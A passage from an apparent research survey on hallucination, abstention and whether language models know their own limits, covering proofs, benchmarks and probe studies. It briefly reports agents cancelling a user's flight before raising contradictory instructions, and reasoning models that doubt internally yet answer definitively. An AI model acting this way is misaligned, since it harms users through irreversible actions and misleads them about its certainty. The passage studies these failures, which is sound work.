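The judge's task in Kalai and colleagues' proof is easier than that of Karbasi and colleagues' detector. The judge's training examples include errors labeled as errors, and it only has to classify most items in a random test correctly. But the generator's task is harder, because it has to match how often different statements appear in the training text.

The generator that names only negative integers fails that requirement. Kalai and colleagues' bound can be applied if the example is restricted to the integers from −1,000 to 1,000,000, with a limit of 1,000, and the training text is half positive integers and half negative ones. The generator gives each negative integer the same probability. A judge based on these probabilities accepts the negative integers and rejects everything else, so it wrongly rejects half of the valid examples. Valid examples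 make up half of the test, so the judge's error rate is 25%. Doubling that rate would imply that the generator errs about half the time, but the bound also subtracts the generator's miscalibration, δ. This is 50 points, because the generator puts all its probability on numbers that make up only half of the text, so the lower bound is zero.

Generating true statements is easy for a system that can choose its subject and harder for one that has to cover everything people write about. A chatbot is in between, because its users choose the subject but it can decline to answer.

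### When no program can know to give up

Other proofs concern what programs can compute, however much data they have. Since the 1930s, logicians have known of yes/no questions that no program can always answer correctly. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses results from learning theory to argue that every computable language model must hallucinate. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) starts from the simpler fact about yes/no questions and considers what changes if the system may abstain.

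One of Imamura's examples is a formal theory of arithmetic, meaning a consistent set of axioms about whole numbers. A sentence is provable if it follows from the axioms and refutable if its negation does. Suppose that a program F always halts with "yes", "no" or "abstain", and that it answers "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. It may give any of the three answers to sentences that are neither. The sentences to which F answers "yes" then form a set that contains every provable sentence and no refutable one, and running F shows whether a sentence is in the set. But Raymond Smullyan showed in 1958 that no program can compute such a set, so F cannot exist.

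The reason is that a logician can use standard methods to write a self-referential sentence of arithmetic that means "F does not answer yes to this sentence". Because F always halts, the axioms can prove what it answers. If F answers "yes", the axioms prove that it does, which refutes the sentence, so F should have answered "no". If F answers "no" or abstains, the axioms prove that it did not answer "yes", which proves the sentence, so F should have answered "yes". Correcting F by hand for this sentence produces a new program, which fails on another such sentence.

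A program that may run forever can eventually answer every provable or refutable sentence without error. It generates all possible proofs one after another, answering "yes" when it finds a proof of the sentence and "no" when it finds a refutation. On the remaining sentences it never stops. Imamura's theorem implies that no one could improve the program so that it abstained on exactly those sentences. In this case, recognizing the boundary is strictly harder than answering every question inside it.

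A program that stops searching for a proof after a million steps always halts and never errs, but it abstains on some provable sentences because their proofs take longer to find. A higher limit lets it settle more sentences, but no fixed limit is enough for all the provable ones. For simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can settle every sentence.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

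Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, found a similar limit for problems with numerical answers. In one example, two chemotherapy treatments deliver drugs at fixed rates, and the task is to give a patient a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. The solution is to use only the faster treatment, or any division between the two if their rates are equal.

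The difficulty comes from the ways a question can describe a number. A rate of one half might appear as "1/2" or as a program that prints better and better approximations to it. If the approximations for two rates have agreed so far, the rates may be equal or may differ at a later decimal place.

Bastounis and colleagues proved that if each problem has a single fixed wording, some AI answers all of them correctly. But an AI that always answers and accepts every equivalent wording must be wrong infinitely often. The paradox is that this AI fails on problems another program can solve. In outline, one can construct a failure by describing the rates with programs that run the AI on the same question it is answering. Once the AI has answered, these programs adjust later decimal places to make the answer wrong. In MATLAB, the resulting question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the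 AI's own program.

They also proved that detecting these errors is strictly harder than solving the problems. Suppose an AI recommends only the first treatment, while an infallible source recommends only the second. If the rates are equal, both answers are right; otherwise, only the source's is. A checker therefore has to determine whether the rates are equal, even though it already has a correct solution. Comparing an answer with a known correct one is enough to check it for yes/no questions, but not for questions that may have several right answers.

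Randomness doesn't help the checker. If a randomized checker has a better than even chance of being right about each question in a collection, some deterministic checker is right about all of them. No deterministic checker is right about every question, so no randomized one can have a better than even chance on every question. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. But the theorem only rules out a guarantee for every possible input, so a checker could still be right about nearly all the questions that people ask.

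Their remedy is again a time limit. The user sets a number of minutes, and the program outputs either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single solution, and it always abstains when the rates are equal. They proved that no program can do all this without a time limit. In practice, the program abstains because its time has run out, and the abstention may not indicate whether a few more minutes would have produced an answer.

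The errors in the chemotherapy example can also be harmless. If the rates first differ at the thousandth decimal place, choosing the slower treatment lengthens the session by far less than anyone could measure. This still counts as an error under the theorem because the recommended durations are far from the correct ones.

### Harmful outputs and endless errors

In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) extend the work on generation to systems that must sometimes abstain. Their generator sees examples of both a true language and a harmful one, which may overlap. It must output new strings that are in the true language but not in the harmful one. If only finitely many such strings exist, or none, it must eventually abstain for good. They argue that this task is at least as hard as identifying the true language.

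A variation on the integer example shows how the need to abstain can make the task impossible. Let all integers be true, and let the harmful ones be either all integers or only those up to some limit n. The opponent reveals harmful integers as though the limit were 1, and adds the next positive integer each time the generator names a number instead of abstaining. If the generator names numbers infinitely often, every integer turns out to be harmful and it should have abstained. If it eventually stops, there is a limit, and the generator should have kept naming numbers above it. Without the duty to abstain, the generator could name a number larger than any it had seen. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also found that generation is possible whenever every pair of candidates leaves infinitely many safe strings, so that the generator never has to abstain.

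*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows a generator to keep making errors forever, as long as they are rare enough. For example, a generator that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in its first million steps, and its long-run error rate is zero. Some collections of languages can be generated with infinitely many errors at a long-run rate of zero, but not with only finitely many errors. For every rate above zero, some collection requires errors at that rate, and for one collection an opponent can prevent any given generator from ever producing a correct string. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) studies similar trade-offs between precision, which measures how much of the output is correct, and recall, which measures how much of the language the output covers.

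These differences appear only for collections too large to put in a numbered list. If every candidate world has a finite description, the worlds can be numbered by sorting their descriptions by length and then alphabetically, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator makes only finitely many errors.

### Ordinary questions

A system that provably errs on infinitely many questions may still err rarely. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. For example, if question number i comes up with probability 1/2ⁱ, the infinitely many questions after the twentieth together come up less than once in a million times. The researchers proved that with enough correct training examples, the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes, even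 where every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs.

Their proof uses a program that memorizes its training examples and returns a blank for anything else. If a blank counted as abstaining, this program would never err. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that it may need an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of up to 20 characters. The proof therefore shows that computability does not force a high error rate, but it does not show that a low rate can be reached with a practical amount of data.

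Results about what is possible in the limit also show little about how a detector performs at any particular moment. A detector that is certain to be right eventually may be wrong about the first trillion statements. Karbasi and colleagues' impossibility result also holds for randomly drawn examples, so it doesn't depend on a hostile opponent. The result assumes that a model counts as faulty if even one of its possible outputs is false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection becomes easier if the detector only has to decide whether the proportion of false outputs exceeds some threshold.

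If an expert can label outputs, estimating that proportion is routine. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen outputs gives a model's error rate to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence, whatever the candidate worlds are. Karbasi and colleagues see their theorem as support for training detectors on labeled errors, and researchers have trained most of their probes of language models this way. But useful detection doesn't always require labels, since the output scores that Orgad and colleagues tested on trivia worked fairly well without any training.

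Birthdays are outside the reach of the computability results altogether, because there are finitely many people and one table could hold all their birthdays.

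## Whether more capable models abstain better, 2025 to 2026

Theorems about what any program could learn do not show how well particular language models abstain. If abstention depended on capability, models that answer more questions correctly should also be better at declining the ones they would get wrong. Several teams tested this in 2025 and 2026, and their results differ, partly because some used unanswerable questions, which mainly test careful reading, while others used questions that test a model's knowledge of its own limits.

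### Questions nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions have an unclear purpose, a false premise, no agreed answer, an answer that depends on opinion, or an answer that may have changed since the model's training. The score is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score, but the team also checked the models' abstentions and found that most were justified.

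Model size made almost no difference on average to how often models abstained. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as the version with 8 billion. Models that gave more right answers tended to abstain more on math problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training. The math problems test reading, while the other questions require a model to recognize that its own information is out of date. Greater capability may therefore help models with reading but not with recognizing the limits of their own knowledge, though this comparison rests on one dataset of each kind.

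Training models to reason in writing made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on math and science, where reasoning training helps most. Ravikumar points out that the average covers only these two pairs, but two other experiments support the finding. Abstention dropped after the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3, a model series with a version released from every stage of post-training. Letting one of the reasoning models write more before answering raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. More reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

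The reasoning models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. A prompt that described when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more and caused few additional unjustified abstentions. Some of the failures therefore came from how the models responded to problems they had detected, and greater capability won't necessarily fix that.

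### Agents that should stop

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a booking system or a file manager. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent can complete one task in each pair as requested. The other task has a single change, such as a broken tool or two records that disagree, that should make the agent stop and report the problem. In one case, a user asks to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

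An agent passes a pair only if it completes one task and declines the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and no other model exceeded 54%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have declined.

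Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to abstain is largely independent of its ability to solve tasks. Within each model, passing one task in a pair was almost unrelated to passing the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved mainly at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved at completing tasks but got worse at abstaining.

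This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the task-completion score measures only whether the agent went ahead with the required actions, not how well it did them. An agent more inclined to proceed will pass more of these tasks and fail more of those it should decline, whatever its abilities. This trade-off lowers the correlation and could hide a real link between skill at a task and skill at noticing what is wrong with it.

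A model can't raise its score on whole pairs just by answering more boldly, and these scores show some sign of progress. GPT-4o, the oldest commercial model in the test, passed 33.0% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 passed 52.5%. But progress was uneven. GPT-5 passed 49.6%, and its successor, GPT-5.1, passed 40.6%. Some recent open models did little better than GPT-4o.

In tasks where the problem emerges only during the work, 74% of failures to abstain came after the problem had already appeared in a tool's output.

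### Invented market data

Nobody can know today whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models 40 such questions and let them give a probability, search the web or decline. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a panel of technical indicators. In a related experiment, Aggarwal replaced every number on the panel with one from another date. The models answered 36.8% of the time with this panel, 37.6% with the real one and 24.5% with a much shorter one.

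How readily a model answered had little to do with its capability. On unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency prices, sports and weather, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini always answered, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86.1% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. All 12 models were almost perfect on questions that could be answered from the panel, so they could read it. The order of Haiku and Opus reversed on the full panels in the experiment with invented numbers, where Haiku answered 45.8% of the time and Opus 12.5%.

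Answering is also not always a mistake here. A model that gives a price a 52% chance of rising has described a near coin flip well, but Aggarwal counts this as a failure to decline. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% counted as failures, the figure of 54.0% would drop to 7.5%. Aggarwal also acknowledges that the weather panels included a rain forecast that probably had some real value. Still, the models' probabilities for prices scored worse than a constant 50% would have.

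A short instruction removed most of the effect. When Aggarwal told the models to decide first whether a question was knowable, they called it unknowable 90% of the time and almost never answered after doing so. With the full panel, the share of questions they answered fell from 54.0% to 10.2%.

Aggarwal also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The fine-tuned model answered none of the 40 original questions, with or without a panel, but it answered every matched question that the data could settle. A small model can therefore learn to recognize this kind of question from a few hundred examples on unrelated subjects. But when the required format left no room for reasoning, some of the trained models could no longer tell the two kinds of question apart, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell to between 46% and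 78%.

### Wrong answers and missing ones

Tests of factual recall measure self-knowledge more directly, because every question has an answer that some models know and others don't. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining earns nothing, so the threshold for answering is again 50% confidence. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

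Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. If a is the share of right answers and n is the net score divided by 100, the share of wrong answers is a − n, and the hallucination rate is

h = (a − n) / (1 − a).

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that only three models had more right answers than wrong ones when the test came out in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it abstained more.

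Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this result mainly to the model's accuracy. It answered 54% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised test, Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) The formula fills in the other missing figures:

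| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 13 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

Much weaker models can have far lower hallucination rates. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate in December 2026 was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, came next at 8%. Before the benchmark was revised, MiniCPM5-1B, which has a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

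These figures can't show that small models know their limits better, since a model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero. Even a knowledgeable model answers fewer questions when it is cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 64, so it can't have answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly.

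The rate also penalizes models that know more. Suppose a small model is 90% sure of its answers to 20 questions out of 100 and 5% sure of the rest, while a large model is 90% sure of 80 and 5% sure of the rest. Both are well calibrated, and both answer only when they are 90% sure. The small model gets 18 right and 2 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 2 out of the 82 questions it didn't get right, or about 2%. The large model gets 72 right and 8 wrong, so its rate is 8 out of 28, or about 29%. Both models are wrong in one answer out of ten, and both decline every question on which they have only a guess. The large model's rate is about twelve times as high because it has far fewer questions to decline.

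A stronger model may also find it harder to recognize the questions it still gets wrong, because it more often knows something about the subject, like the model in OpenAI's example that knows some Māori. The test doesn't measure how many of the declined questions each model would have answered correctly, which we would also need to know to compare how well two models abstain.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge and restraint can improve together. Before the revision, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, so it answered 24% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of about 73%. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, got half as many wrong on a harder set of questions and had a lower hallucination rate.

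Fable 5.2's net score would be much lower with a larger penalty for errors. At a confidence target of 0.9, where Kalai and colleagues' scoring deducts nine points per error, the same responses would score 79 − 108 = −29, though the model might abstain more if the prompt stated the penalty.

### Allowing for skill

A fair comparison needs a measure of confidence that doesn't rise just because a model is better at the task. AUROC does rise for that reason, as shown by signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe decisions based on noisy evidence. Suppose someone must decide whether a word is missing from a sentence. The strength of the evidence follows one bell curve when a word is missing and another when it isn't. The distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and a larger d′ makes the task easier.

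An ideal observer chooses the likelier option and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the midpoint between the curves. If both options are equally common and d′ is 1, the observer is right 69% of the time and the AUROC of its confidence is 0.66. If d′ is 2, it is right 84% of the time and the AUROC is 0.80. The observer uses all the information it has in both cases, but the higher AUROC makes it look better at judging itself when it is more skilled at the task.

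Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the real d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when confidence ratings reflect all the available information. If an observer had a d′ of 2 but its confidence ratings were no better than those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, its M-ratio would be 0.5.

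In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three tasks with two options each. They measured each model's M-ratio, which is how well it uses its information to judge itself. All the M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1. On the task of detecting whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, GPT-5's d′, a measure of skill at the task, was more than twice that of the other two models, but its M-ratio was not clearly higher by a margin that would matter in practice.

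The M-ratio doesn't work for open questions such as "When was she born?", because these don't ask for a choice between two options. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first used it for such questions anyway, treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio was bound to be close to 1. The remaining differences between models reflected the shapes of their confidence distributions. Cacioli withdrew the ratio and replaced it with

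meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness).

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and I is how much of it disappears once we know the model's confidence. For the system that got 40 of 100 birthdays right, H is 0.97 bits. The flat version scores 0 and the perfect version scores 1. The two-level version, which separates well-known people from obscure ones, removes 0.30 bits and scores 0.30.

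This measure applies to any kind of question and adjusts for how often a model is right. It doesn't fully replace the M-ratio, because it doesn't compare the model's confidence with the best its information would allow. The two ideal observers with d′ values of 1 and 2 would score about 0.06 and 0.19, although neither could do better.

Cacioli used the new measure on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and an earlier version of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. That pattern turned out to be largely a grading error. The automatic grader often marked right answers as wrong when they appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers. These are the corrected results:

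| Model | Trivia accuracy | Score on trivia | Score on Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On trivia, the rank correlation between accuracy and the new measure is −0.80, but with only four models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance a third of the time. On real Google searches, the correlation is zero. Cacioli no longer claims that accuracy and the measure are linked, and warns that some grading errors remain.

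Differences in confidence still matter for abstention. When each model answered only the half of the trivia questions it was most confident about, the post-trained Llama got 82.8% of those right and Gemma got 80.1%, although Gemma was more accurate when both had to answer every question.

### A score for honesty about limits

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, used only the models' answers and the confidence they stated. They wrote 3,000 questions in four equal groups, about invented names, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and documents from which they had removed the requested value. The score, which they call the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, is

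0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of falsehoods + 0.25 × calibration.

Restraint is the share of questions that a model declines or answers with a qualification. Avoidance of falsehoods is the share on which it doesn't give an unqualified wrong answer. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy on unqualified answers.

Fourteen models scored between 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) and 0.81 (Claude Sonnet 5). The developer seemed to matter more than the model's capability. The top four were all Claude models, including Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, which scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 mini, a much newer model, scored 0.41. In all four pairs of models from the same family, the newer one scored higher, but only by 0.05 on average.

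When the missing values were put back into the documents, the models got 99.2% of the questions right, and GPT-5.4 mini got all of them right. The low scores therefore did not come from an inability to read the documents. But these questions were too easy to rank the models by capability, so a harder test might still have shown a link between capability and abstention.

The score also favors caution. A model that declined every question would get 0.75 just for restraint and avoiding falsehoods, which is higher than the total scores of ten of the fourteen models, though its calibration would be undefined. Only the document questions had answerable counterparts that could show whether a model declined too often. The automatic classifier made errors that favored the Claude models, but those models kept the top four places when people labeled a sample of the responses.

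Scores on the four groups of questions support the distinction between reading and self-knowledge. Models that did well on invented names also did well on recent events and obscure facts, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 among the three groups. Scores on the documents with missing values were nearly unrelated to the other scores, with correlations between −0.21 and 0.02, though fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the documents but tenth on invented names, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranked eleventh on the documents but first on invented names.

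## Whether the signal is self-knowledge, 2025 to 2026

A detector that marked every answer about an obscure person's birthday as wrong would work well on most language models, and someone could build it without examining any of them. Similarly, when a probe predicts that an answer will be wrong, it may be detecting a limit of that particular model, or it may be responding to a question that is hard for all models or to a clue in the visible text.

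A system that only has to decline some questions can use any of these signals. But a detector based on general difficulty will miss the easy facts that a particular model lacks, and a detector based on wording may fail on questions from a new source. Only a signal specific to the model would show that the model has information about its own limits.

### Ignorance that models share

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) produced the largest map of knowledge boundaries so far. They wrote questions in Arabic and English about 791,060 facts of Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, and asked each of five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, every question eight times. They counted a fact as known if at least three quarters of a model's answers were right, unknown if fewer than a quarter were, and weak otherwise.

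Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even for the most viewed tenth of subjects, at least 58% were unknown to every model tested. For pairs of models from different families, 75% to 91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both. Of the facts known to at least one, only 16% to 61% were known to both.

Chance alone would produce part of this contrast. Two models that each missed a random 85% of the facts would overlap by 74%, while two that each knew a random 10% would overlap by about 5%. The actual overlap is 5 to 12 times the chance level for known facts, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown ones. Models therefore tend to learn the same facts as well as miss the same ones, and knowledge is "private" only in that the absolute overlap is small.

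The overlap lets researchers predict one model's limits from another's. When Aijaz and colleagues used one model's list of unknown facts to flag facts that a model from a different family wouldn't know, 76% to 99% of the flagged facts were unknown to the second model. That is 4 to 22 points better than calling every fact unknown. Researchers can therefore find much of a new model's boundary without examining its internals or asking it questions. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar had used a similar idea in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023), where a weaker model's confidence helped to judge a stronger model's answers.

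As in OpenAI's Māori example, total ignorance was easier to detect than partial knowledge. A single answer was nearly enough to identify an unknown fact. If that answer was wrong, the fact was unknown 91% to 97% of the time, compared with base rates of 71% to 88%. Telling known facts from weak ones took at least four answers. For facts in these two groups, a label based on one answer matched the label based on all eight only 57% to 79% of the time, but a label based on four answers matched it 88% to 94% of the time.

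However, someone has to compare each sampled answer with the answer key. These figures therefore show how easily a researcher can map the boundary, but not how easily a model can find it while answering a user. The same limit applies to a simulated filter that reduced Gemma 4 12B's wrong answers in Arabic from 90.3% to 1.6% of questions, because the filter let a question through only if a first answer matched the key.

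A trained linear probe needs no answer key to separate known from unknown facts. Before the model had written anything, the probe did this with an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that using the probe first would cut the time needed to map all the facts for Gemma 4 12B from 39 hours to about 3 on a machine with eight processors.

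The probe's test set contained only the two extremes, with equal numbers of known facts and facts the model never got right in eight attempts. It left out weak facts, where deciding whether to abstain is hardest, so the AUROC on ordinary questions is probably lower. Question length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.58, and subject popularity at most 0.60, so neither explains the result. But the controls did not include a separate program that reads the whole question, which might do well because the models' unknown facts overlap so much.

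The models' responses to unknown facts varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B answered that it didn't know for 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic but only 5.0% in English, and all five models hedged more in Arabic than in English. Two of the three models tested with written reasoning wrote about twice as much about unknown facts as about known ones. At least 98.8% of the reasoning on unknown facts led to a wrong answer, so long reasoning was a visible sign that the answer might be wrong.

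### Clues in the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a separate classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier used the output of a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, and had no access to Llama's hidden states or answers. It still reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets, while earlier researchers had reported scores above 0.80 for probes on this kind of data.

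A question's subject and format give clues to whether an answer will be marked correct. For example, guesses are more often right on yes/no questions. Faulty answer keys also mark some correct answers as wrong, as when a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

To weaken these clues, the team removed yes/no questions or tested on subjects that were absent from the training data, depending on the dataset. These are the AUROCs before and after:

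| Dataset | Question only, before | Probe, before | Question only, after | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (longer answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, the probe scored 0.89, but a classifier given only the question scored 0.83, so the probe's score is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. With the subjects separated, the probe fell to 0.70, but its lead over the question-only classifier doubled to about 13 points. The lead was largest on HotpotQA without its yes/no questions, at 0.73 against 0.55. On Explain, the lead shrank from 15 points to 7.

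So some signal remains, but it is much weaker than the original scores suggest. The remaining lead is an upper limit on self-knowledge, because a larger encoder might narrow it by using clues that this one missed.

A much simpler signal generalized better to new subjects. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) as its confidence. This gave an AUROC of 0.73 on ParaRel and 0.76 on Mintaka after the controls, slightly better than the probe, which used thousands of numbers. A few probabilities contain almost no information about a question's subject, so a classifier trained on them has little chance to learn which subjects are hard.

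### Recall without truth

Even a signal that comes from the model may reflect something other than whether its answer is right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. For example, a model may strongly associate Barack Obama with Chicago. That association gives a right answer when the prompt asks where he studied and a wrong one when it asks where he was born. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may answer Portland, but not because it associates her with that city.

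The team collected 12,293 completions each from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To find out how much a wrong answer depended on the name, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A wrong answer counted as an association error if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama made 1,406 association errors and 7,381 others. The AUROCs for separating each kind from right answers were very different:

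| Signal (Llama 3 8B) | Association errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For the errors that probes detect well, Wikipedia page views work nearly as well as the hidden state. Popularity was far less useful in the Arabic data, where even the popular subjects were mostly unknown. For association errors, page views and output probabilities are useless, and the best probe is only moderately better than chance.

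The sorting rule creates some of this difficulty, because it selects wrong answers that depend on the name the way right answers do. But the two kinds of error also differed in parts of the model that the rule didn't use. For instance, corrupting the hidden states at the name affected association errors about as strongly as right answers, and other errors much less.

Association errors, which are hard to detect, made up 16% of Llama's errors overall. For the most popular third of subjects, 14% of all completions were association errors and 34% were other errors, so nearly three in ten errors were association errors. For the least popular subjects, almost none of the errors were. A system tested on obscure names could therefore seem to recognize its limits far better than it would on subjects people often ask about.

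Fine-tuning a model to decline prompts also failed to separate association errors from right answers. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 prompts on which it had made other kinds of errors, and to keep its right answers on 1,000 more. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to other errors, 28% of those that had led to association errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on association errors instead, it declined only 33% of new prompts that had led to such errors.

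This fits the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed refusal even though the model lacked the fact. It also suggests that more training of the same kind won't remove such errors, at least in a model of this size, because the hidden states contain too little information to distinguish them from correct recall.

### Clues in the answer

To show that a model holds information its text doesn't reveal, a probe has to do better than a method that only reads the text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) made this comparison for ordinary generated answers in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. On new data, a classifier that used ten features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes.

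They also found that crude rules for labeling answers as right or wrong could create a probe signal that survived tests on new data. For example, if a grader tends to mark long answers as wrong, a probe that detects long answers will seem to detect errors wherever that grader is used. This is a reason to be cautious about earlier results whose labels came from simple text matching.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of hidden states with baselines that used only information about the prompt, including a rough category of difficulty. Using hidden states improved accuracy in predicting whether answers were right by 2.4 points over the best baseline, but reduced it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. Both differences were within the variation between test runs. The paper points out that hidden states must contain the decision to decline,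 since they produce it, but need not represent whether an answer is true, since that depends on the world.

The most careful results on the other side show a small gain from hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much they added to a baseline that combined several kinds of information from the output. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama, but the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left almost no room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, so hidden states contained some additional information about errors.

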